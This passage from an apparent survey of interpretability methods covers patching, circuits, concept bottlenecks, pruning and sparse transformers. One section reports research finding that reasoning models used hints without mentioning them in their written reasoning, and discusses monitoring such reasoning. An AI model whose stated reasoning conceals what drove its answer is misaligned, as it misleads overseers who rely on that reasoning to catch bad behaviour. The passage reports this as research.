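Activation patching copies one part's activation from one run into another and measures how much the answer changes. The earlier example, in which the answer changed from Paris to Rome, used this method. The copied value is at least one that the part produces on a real input, although it may never naturally occur alongside the other activations in the second run.

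The direction of copying matters when parts of a network can substitute for each other. If either of two attention heads can supply the right name, copying one head's activation from a run with the wrong answer into a run with the right answer has no effect, because the other head still works. Copying it from the right run into the wrong one corrects the answer. Someone who tests only one direction could miss both heads or miss that either one is enough.

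Patching needs a separate run for every part, which gets expensive in a large model. A common shortcut, often called attribution patching, estimates all the effects from a gradient:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the part's current activation, a′ is the activation to copy in, and m is the quantity of interest, such as the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation cover every part at once.

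The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate. If m = max(0, a − 2), replacing a = 0 with a′ = 5 raises m by 3, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Replacing a = 5 with a′ = 0 lowers m by 3, but the slope at 5 is 1, so the estimate is −5. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same problem in attention. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes barely change its attention, so gradients understate the effect of removing an earlier part. The estimate is best used to choose which parts to patch directly.

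### A circuit from start to finish

Given the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good language model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. They worked backwards from the answer:

1. The heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name.
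2. Patching what these heads receive leads to a group called S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John".
3. The S-inhibition heads depend in turn on earlier heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice.

The algorithm finds the repeated name, rules it out and copies the remaining name. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some of these heads lower the score of the correct name.

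To test the circuit, the researchers fixed all the other heads at their average activations on similar sentences with three different names. On average, the full model scored the right name 3.56 above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scored it 3.10 above, or 87% as much. This is a good result, but a circuit can match the model's average preference without explaining why the model fails on some prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only about 80% of such prompts right.

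Removing the three main name movers reduced the average preference by only about 5%, because backup heads began copying the name in their place. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the results, because a complete circuit should react as the model does. They report that this and their other tests support the explanation but also reveal gaps.

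The 87% figure applies to one way of removing heads. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues retested published circuits and found that such scores were very sensitive to apparently minor choices, such as whether to remove whole heads or the connections between them. This is partly because the choice changes what the circuit has to do. If the other heads' outputs are replaced with their average over similar sentences, that average still contains the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. If the other heads output zero, the circuit has to supply that information too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises a related doubt about subnetworks found by other methods, since adversarial removal seemed important for identifying the parts that really mattered.

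Wang and colleagues did much of their search by hand. ACDC, a method from 2023, automates it by testing each connection between parts and deleting those whose removal barely changes the output. This saves labour, but the result still depends on the prompts, the replacement values and the threshold for deleting a connection. The search also has the problems of computing time and multiple answers described under the mathematical results.

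### Tracing circuits through a replacement model

Heads and neurons often have several meanings, so researchers at Anthropic built circuits out of learned features. In 2025 they replaced a model's neuron blocks with the cross-layer transcoders described earlier. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how strongly each active feature influences the others and the answer. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku the question about Dallas that Arora and colleagues later used, the graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. Suppressing the Texas features in the original model changed its answer, which supports the reading that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

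The features never reproduce a block's output exactly, so the method adds the missing part as an error term. Suppose a block raises the score for "Austin" by 10 points and its features account for 7. The error term supplies the other 3, but the graph doesn't show what produces them. If a researcher changes the Texas feature in the replacement model, the error stays at 3, although the missing part might have changed in the real network. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why a head attends to one word rather than another. The Anthropic team said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

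Bushnaq and colleagues point out that influence graphs, including their own, show how much one part of a model affected another on a given input, but can't be used to calculate the model's output. A different prompt may need a different graph.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

In 2022 Meng and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores facts such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". They added noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer gave the right answer, then reset one internal state at a time to its value from the undisturbed run. Resetting the output of neuron blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, did much to restore the answer. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one such block so that the model gives a new answer for the same subject. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the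 fact was stored.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. Hase and colleagues tested this across many facts in 2023 and found almost no relationship between tracing results and edit success. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

One possible reason is that an edit can override a fact without removing it. If an early block adds 3 to the score for Seattle, an engineer can change a later block to add 5 for Rome whenever the Space Needle is mentioned. The model now answers "Rome", but the original association remains and might affect its answer to a differently worded question. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a fact is stored.

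Locating a mechanism could still help limit an edit's side effects. The swap of "np" and "pd" is encouraging, but Vigouroux and Sharkey didn't compare it with equally careful edits elsewhere in the model. Bushnaq and colleagues altered one subcomponent by hand so that their model would complete emoticons with an "o", and they compared this edit with an ordinary fine-tuning method. Fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With only ten examples, fine-tuning was still better near the emoticons, but the hand edit did less damage elsewhere. They had picked a task that suited their method, so this advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

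## Training networks to have readable representations

The methods described so far examine a network after training, and it is often unclear whether their explanations match the network's computation. Some intrinsic methods try to avoid this problem by making named concepts part of the computation from the start.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model reaches its answer in two steps. Its first part, g, gives the input x a score for each concept on a list that people have chosen and named. The second part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for deep networks. Their method needs training data with labels for the answer y and for every concept cⱼ. The joint version minimises

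L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and λ sets the balance between them. Engineers can also train g and f separately. In the sequential version, f learns from the scores g produces, and in the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels.

Suppose a version of the small classifier has three concepts (fur, slit pupils and wheels) and computes its answer as follows:

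cat = fur + 4 × slit pupils, dog = 3 × fur, car = 4 × wheels

For a badly lit photograph of a cat, the concept scores are 0.9 for fur, 0.3 for slit pupils and 0 for wheels. These give class scores of 2.1 for cat and 2.7 for dog, so the model answers "dog". A person who looks at the photograph can see the slit pupils and change the slit-pupil score to 1. The cat score then rises to 4.9 and the model answers "cat".

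Koh and colleagues tested such models on grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. They also tested them on identifying 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Model | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
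| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on the X-rays, but it increased the error on the birds by a few percentage points. Correcting only two concepts per X-ray lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when the researchers set λ to 0.01 on the X-ray task, so that the concept labels had little effect on training, corrections slightly increased the error.

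### Leakage

Correcting a concept score can make the model's prediction wrong when the scores carry information beyond what their names suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose g gives every cat a fur score of 0.9 and every dog a fur score of 0.8. Both scores correctly indicate fur, but f can tell the animals apart by predicting "cat" whenever the score is above 0.85. If a person then corrects a dog's score from 0.8 to 1, the model classifies the dog as a cat.

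Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training X-ray models with a single concept each. A predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models, which estimated the same concept from the X-ray, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. Their errors could be lower only if their concept scores also contained other information about the X-ray.

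The sequential and independent models showed much less of this leakage, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested independent training as the remedy. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in a sequential model too. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained g to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Neither concept applied to any remaining digit, so the true concept labels could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A network given only the two scores still classified 69% of digits correctly as odd or even, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores show how much each digit resembles a four or a five, and this resemblance carries a good deal of information about which digit it is.

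Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before passing them on would not necessarily stop the leakage. It would remove the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 in the fur example, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about the data. They also added an unlabelled neuron to the bottleneck to capture what the concepts missed, but the named concepts still leaked information.

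Removing leakage can also reduce a model's accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this loss is hard to avoid because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, an independent bottleneck got 47.6% right, while a hybrid with the same concepts and 500 unlabelled neurons got 73.3%.

To keep the hybrid correctable, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that measures its errors after every concept score is replaced with the true value. Corrections then improved its answers. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest weights matched those of the independent model, about as many as matched between two independent models. This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts sensibly. But its extra 26 points of accuracy come from information the concepts don't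 contain, so the concepts can only partly explain its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and argues that a partial explanation is still useful.

People rarely correct every concept, though. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained hybrids with this loss on 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders. In 91.2% of these orders, the average loss at some point was higher than with no corrections. Adding a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced this to 51.4%. Most of the harm was slight, and accuracy stayed near 78% throughout. Still, they prove that the harm has no upper limit, even for models that come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage.

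Researchers can measure leakage by how much more information a predicted concept gives about the answer than the concept's true value does. But a low score doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and only 0.002 for an energy-based variant, in a comparison with one random seed. The variant scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

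### Separating concepts inside a layer

Concept whitening removes correlations between the axes of a layer's activation space and rotates the space during training so that examples of each named concept lie as far as possible along that concept's own axis. Some axes can remain unnamed, and the answer doesn't have to pass through a narrow bottleneck.

Removing correlation doesn't make two quantities independent. If z is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then z and z² have zero correlation, although z determines z². Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to recognise digits below four and could still predict each of the concepts "is a one", "is a two" and "is a three" from any of the axes they examined. This is partly because each axis corresponds to a whole map of activations, which the usual tests of purity reduce to a single number.

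Other methods try to separate factors without any concept labels. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an input as a list of uncertain values, each with a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and learns to rebuild the input from random draws of those values. The β-VAE, which dates from 2017, minimises

reconstruction loss + β Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The penalty is zero when every value follows the standard bell curve regardless of the input, but then the values carry no information about the input. If a value varies across inputs and the encoder gives it a spread of only 0.1 for each input, the penalty averages about 2.3 with β = 1, as in an ordinary VAE, and 9.2 with β = 4. Penalizing information more heavily is meant to push the network to give each independent factor its own value.

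The theorem described earlier shows that independence alone can't identify the right factors. Locatello and colleagues also compared a large number of trained models and found that a model with poor settings and a lucky random seed could beat one with good settings and an unlucky seed. They did not find that more disentangled representations helped models learn later tasks from fewer examples.

### Prototype networks

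A prototype network explains its answer by pointing to examples. The best-known version is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It learns several prototypes for each class, and each prototype is the latent representation of a patch from a training photograph. For a new photograph, the network finds the patch whose representation is closest to each prototype and converts the distance d into a similarity:

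s = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant. A patch at d² = 0.1 gets a similarity of about 2.4, and one at d² = 3 gets about 0.3. The class scores are weighted sums of these similarities, so the network can display a bird's wing next to the matching wing from a training photograph and show how much the match added to the score.

The arithmetic is faithful, but d measures distance in a space that the network learned, and two patches that are close in that space need not look alike to a person. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that crafted noise, and even JPEG compression artefacts, could make ProtoPNet match patches for reasons that a person looking at them could not understand. In *HIVE* (2022), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were, and found that their judgements differed from the network's. The explanations also led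 people to trust wrong predictions. A displayed match therefore shows which patches the network compared, but not why it scored them as similar.

### Models that state their reasons

Engineers can also train a model to explain its answers in words. Suppose the small classifier learns to write captions from human examples such as "a dog, because it has floppy ears". It might recognise dogs by the grass around them and still write about ears, because training rewards captions that resemble the human ones. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ordinary training likewise doesn't tie a language model's written reasoning to the internal computation that produces its answer.

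In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text before answering. They added hints to questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Further training to answer correctly made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

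These models could use a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. But a harder problem may force a model to write down its intermediate steps, and Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes written reasoning worth monitoring. It could stop being informative as training methods change. Written reasoning therefore seems more useful for catching some bad behaviour than for ruling it out.

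### Language models with built-in concepts

Language is a difficult case for concept bottlenecks because no list of concepts covers everything people write about. Madsen and colleagues, a team at Guide Labs, built a list of over 33,000 concepts and trained a separate system to label more than a trillion tokens with them. They then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that fills in masked tokens in blocks. Just before the output, the model passes its hidden state through a layer of concepts, so that the score of any token y is an exact sum:

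score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. If "football" contributes 4 points to the score for "goal", removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 4.

The exact sum covers only the last step. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers classified the text as being about football, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. Leakage can occur here too, as in their example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The sum would include the concept's correct effect on the output, but under a misleading name.

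Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models differ from it in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making a model interpretable. The team made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale, while the team's measures of interpretability improved. These results are encouraging, but they come from the developers, who also chose the measures.

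*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several concept-based designs at a much smaller scale, with 623 concepts and 5 to 10 million parameters. Its version of Steerling has 6.07 million parameters, compared with 4.21 million for the plain model, so the additions make up 31% of the total. In Steerling-8B the concept layer makes up only 4%, so tests on tiny models can greatly exaggerate the parameter overhead.

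### Should interpretable models replace explanations?

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, whose group helped develop ProtoPNet, argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model's behaviour everywhere could replace the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where. She also argued that interpretable models are often just as accurate, especially on data with meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records.

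Her first point applies most clearly to a second model that imitates the first, as an SAE's reconstruction does. It applies less to ablation, which measures the original network directly. But Koh and colleagues provide some support for building concepts into the network. Linear probes on their standard bird network got 9.3% of concept labels wrong, compared with 3.1% for the joint bottleneck.

Leakage is the main difficulty for her argument. A concept bottleneck guarantees that the concept scores affect the answer, but the scores may not measure the concepts they are named after. Margeloiu and colleagues had to check this with post hoc analysis, which interpretable models were supposed to make unnecessary.

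Her claim about accuracy is best supported where experts already have a nearly complete list of concepts. In the knee task, the true values of all ten concepts predict the grade with an error of only 0.16, and the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. With 22 bird concepts, the choice was between a large loss of accuracy and a model that relies partly on unnamed information. The same choice arises on a larger scale with language models, which is why Steerling-8B needs the term ρ(y). Rudin's advice seems right for a medical grading system, provided that someone also checks for leakage. It is less useful to people who have to assess a finished general-purpose model.

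## Pruning, sparse training and compression

Giving a network fewer parts can also make it easier to understand. Engineers can delete weights from a trained network (pruning) or allow only a few weights during training (sparse training). They developed pruning to save memory and computing time, and interpretability researchers later asked whether smaller networks were also easier to interpret.

### Magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

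Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. This is only a rule of thumb, because a weight's contribution also depends on the activation it multiplies. A weight of 2 on a neuron that never activates contributes nothing, while a weight of 0.1 on a neuron that outputs 50 contributes 5. Accuracy usually falls after pruning, so engineers retrain the remaining weights.

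Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used pruning to ask whether a network needs all its weights in order to learn. The experiment has five steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete some of the weights with the smallest magnitudes.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network, and go back to step 3 to remove more.

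The small networks reached about the same test accuracy as the full ones in about as many training steps. Frankle and Carbin called these small networks winning tickets. They hypothesized that a large random network already contains small subnetworks whose connections and starting values happen to suit learning. For larger networks, researchers later changed step 4 to reset the weights to their values from early in training.

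If each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left after n rounds. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned the image classifier ResNet-50 this way. After eight rounds, the network still had its full accuracy with 16.8% of its weights. The same share of the small classifier's 53,850 weights would be about 9,000.

The weights that a network can lose to pruning are the frivolous ones that Räuker and colleagues list as a hazard, since explaining one may reveal little about the network. But accuracy falls immediately after pruning, so the network was using at least some of the deleted weights, and retraining shifted their function to the remaining ones.

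### Neurons to delete and neurons to merge

Frivolous neurons are either prunable or redundant. Engineers can delete a prunable neuron without changing anything else, but to remove a redundant one they must adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

Suppose two neurons in the small classifier always have the same activation a, and the first adds 3a to the dog score while the second adds 2a. The second neuron is redundant because an engineer can delete it and raise the first one's outgoing weight from 3 to 5 without changing the score for any photograph. It is not prunable, because deleting it without adjusting that weight lowers the total contribution from 5a to 3a. If a is 1 and the cat score is 4, the answer then changes from dog to cat.

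A neuron can also be prunable without being redundant. For example, the only neuron in a layer that responds to grass is prunable if its outgoing weights are all zero. *Frivolous Units* (2019) calls both prunable and redundant neurons "frivolous". It constructs wide networks with more of one kind but not the other, and reports that in trained networks the number of frivolous neurons tends to grow faster than the network itself.

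Prunable and redundant neurons mislead researchers in different ways. A prunable neuron may have a clear description even though it has no effect. A redundant neuron has an effect, but ablating it alone reveals only part of what the pair does. In the example, researchers who ablated each neuron separately would measure an effect of 3a for the first and 2a for the second, although the network has one dog signal of strength 5a.

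### Are pruned networks easier to read?

Removing a network's frivolous parts should make it easier to interpret if those parts get in the way. Räuker and colleagues cite two studies that seem to disagree on whether it helps. They report that Frankle and Bau found single neurons no more interpretable after pruning, while *Exploiting Kernel Sparsity and Entropy for Interpretable CNN Compression* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2018) found the remaining neurons more interpretable.

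Frankle and Bau used Network Dissection, which checks whether a neuron's active regions overlap with a labelled concept. They counted the neurons that matched a concept in the last group of layers, before and after pruning, in three networks with different random initializations. Pruning removed weights but no neurons, so the count could have risen. It stayed about the same until accuracy began to fall, and then it fell too.

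Li and colleagues compressed convolutional networks by replacing similar filters with shared ones. In these networks, each feature map (one neuron's activations across the picture) passes through many small filters on its way to the next layer. The researchers scored each map by the size and variety of its filters, and kept more distinct filters for maps with high scores. ResNet-50 became 2.9 times smaller, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among its top five predictions fell by 0.35 percentage points.

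| | Frankle and Bau | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-50 | ResNets and DenseNets, including ResNet-50 |
| Compression | Delete small weights one by one | Share similar filters; drop the least important maps |
| Retraining | Almost from the start | Brief |
| Evidence on interpretability | Count of neurons that match a concept, before and after | Pictures of feature maps from one layer, for a photograph of a bird |
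| Result | No gain | No comparison before and after |

The differences in method could matter, but the last two rows explain the disagreement. In the pictures, high-scoring maps show the bird and its background, and low-scoring maps show less of the bird. This suggests that the score picks out informative maps, but it doesn't show that any neuron became easier to interpret. The word "interpretable" in the title describes how the method chooses what to compress. This source therefore doesn't support the survey's claim of a gain, and of the two findings, only Frankle and Bau's negative result is based on a measurement. That measurement is also limited, since Network Dissection can't detect whether a neuron became clearer about something outside its list of concepts.

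*Concept-Monitor* (2023) found more interpretable neurons as pruning went on, in networks whose remaining weights had just been reset to their random starting values. Neurons for simple concepts such as colours appeared before any retraining, while the number of texture neurons fell. The choice of which weights to delete comes from a trained network, so it carries some of what that network learned. The finding is compatible with Frankle and Bau's result, because they measured networks after retraining.

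### Whether an explanation survives compression

The number of interpretable neurons can stay stable under pruning even when many neurons lose or change their labels. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the neurons that had been interpretable in the original network still were, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Only about 56% of the originally interpretable neurons therefore kept their label. Pruning may not have caused all of this change, because they also retrained the networks almost from the start. A fair comparison would require retraining the full network from the same early point and counting how many labels change without pruning.

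An explanation of a large model may not apply to a compressed copy, even if the two give identical answers. For example, an engineer could halve the four-neuron network described earlier by keeping either of its two minimal circuits, which give the same answers by different algorithms.

Whether an explanation of a network still holds after compression probably depends on the kind of compression. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits but keeps every neuron and connection, so most explanations should carry over if the rounding is mild. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to copy the original's outputs. The new network need not compute them in the same way, so a circuit found in the original is only a hypothesis about the new one. In either case, it is safest to repeat the ablations on the compressed model.

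### Transformers trained with few connections

Pruning starts from a network trained with all its connections. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models with few connections from the start (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They reasoned that a neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over many other neurons.

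They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in the model.

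To extract circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave each node (a neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information) an on/off switch, much like the weight masks described earlier. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training data. They trained the switches to leave as few nodes on as possible while the model still did the task with a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer.

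The main comparison used a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, because performance collapsed when the researchers removed only the circuit.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

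1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive signal produces a double mark and a negative signal a single one.

Suppose the string is 20 tokens long, and the head gives the opening mark a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. The mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or about 0.89, of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.89 or −0.89, which is enough to tell the two apart.

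A second circuit offers a better test because its explanation predicts mistakes. This circuit closes a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. It detects open brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Suppose a flat list has one open bracket and a nested list has two. In a text of ten tokens, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. In a text of 20 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.1, so the model should wrongly close it with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since the researchers predicted the failure from the circuit before looking for it.

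The team explained three circuits in detail. All three looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Even the string circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses only nine of them. The bracket circuit's main components have 283, and the team doubts that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

### The cost of sparse weights

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions. But the models remain small, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

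Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. The researchers think better software could narrow this gap but not close it, so they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

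They therefore tried to explain dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second edit, about whether a line of code ends in a colon, had a weaker effect. The edits suggest that the two models share some features, though the models could still use them in different circuits. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

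### Are the small circuits faithful?

Jacob Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the work's main results, but also presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computations.

The extraction method may find a circuit that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't, because the switches are trained, like the weight masks. The search also holds the nodes outside the circuit at their averages, whereas in the full model they vary and may change what the circuit's nodes do. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the nodes outside the circuit take values from random training examples instead of their averages. The bracket circuit passed a different check, because the full model made the mistakes predicted from the circuit. Without such a check, a small circuit is best treated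 as a hypothesis about how the full model works.

### Simple circuits and meaningful neurons

Sparse connections might simplify circuits, and they might also make single neurons meaningful. Either can be true without the other, although researchers often conflate the two claims. A neuron with two incoming weights, one from a dog detector and one from a car detector, has simple connections but is still polysemantic, while a neuron with 1,024 incoming weights may respond only to dogs.

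The evidence for simpler circuits is much stronger. The sixteenfold difference is large, although it depends on the extraction method that Drori questions. Ordinary dense models can also yield a short list of parts, and Arora and colleagues needed only on the order of 100 neurons for verb agreement in one. But each of those neurons still has thousands of connections. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the main advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee sparse interactions between parts, without the many small weights that interference produces.

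Evidence that sparsity makes single neurons more interpretable is mixed. Frankle and Bau found no gain from pruning, and Räuker and colleagues cite a study that found none from sparse attention. In the OpenAI models, some nodes in the string circuit had one meaning across all the training data and others didn't. The team also limited activations, so both that limit and the sparse weights may have helped give some nodes a single meaning.

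Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights rather than neurons. They deleted one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". They scored each rule by the share of the weight's effect on the loss that it accounted for. For example, if deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies removes 0.0009 of this while restoring it everywhere else removes 0.0001, the rule scores 0.9. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and cover at most half of the text.

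The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule. In the last column, the rule had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

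The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one has over six times as many weights with a reliable rule as the other, but in every model at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters of the sparse models have an explanation, but this counts all the zeros as explained. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so weights with more abstract roles automatically count as unexplained. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules.

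One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers, so most methods would label it a digit detector. It has nine nonzero incoming weights. According to the rules, some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The label is correct but leaves out these differences, which are visible only because the neuron has so few connections. The rules describe when each weight matters, but not what it computes.

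## Modular networks

Sparse training limits how many connections a network has, while modularity concerns how those connections are arranged. If a network consisted of parts that hardly affected each other, a researcher could study each part separately and then work out how they combine.

Structural modularity means that neurons form groups with dense connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Functional modularity means that the groups do distinct jobs. A network can have either kind of modularity without the other. If the small classifier consists of two unconnected halves, and each has learned by itself to tell cats, dogs and cars apart, the structure is modular but both halves do the same job. Suppose instead that one group detects dogs, another detects cars, and strong negative weights let each group switch the other off. The jobs are then distinct, but some of the network's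 strongest connections run between the groups.

### Grouping neurons by their weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modularity in networks that nobody had trained to be modular. They treated each network as a graph, in which every neuron is a point and every weight is a line between two points. The strength of a line is the absolute value of the weight. They scored a division into groups X₁, …, X_k by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

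n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the connection strengths of all the neurons in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice, once for each end. If two groups each have internal connections with a total strength of 9, and the connections between them have a total strength of 2, then each group has a volume of 9 + 9 + 2 = 20, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's volume that comes from connections leaving it, here 0.1.

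Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds an approximate answer in three steps:

1. Put the connection strengths in a matrix, divide each row by its total, and subtract the result from the identity matrix. This gives the graph's normalised Laplacian.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
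3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates, and group neurons that lie close together.

If every neuron in the two-group example sends exactly a tenth of its connection strength to the other group, one eigenvector assigns 1 to every neuron in the first group and −1 to every neuron in the second. The third step then separates the groups easily.

A network can have a low n-cut just because a few of its weights are large. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The table shows some of their results with 12 groups, averaged over five training runs.

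| Network | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
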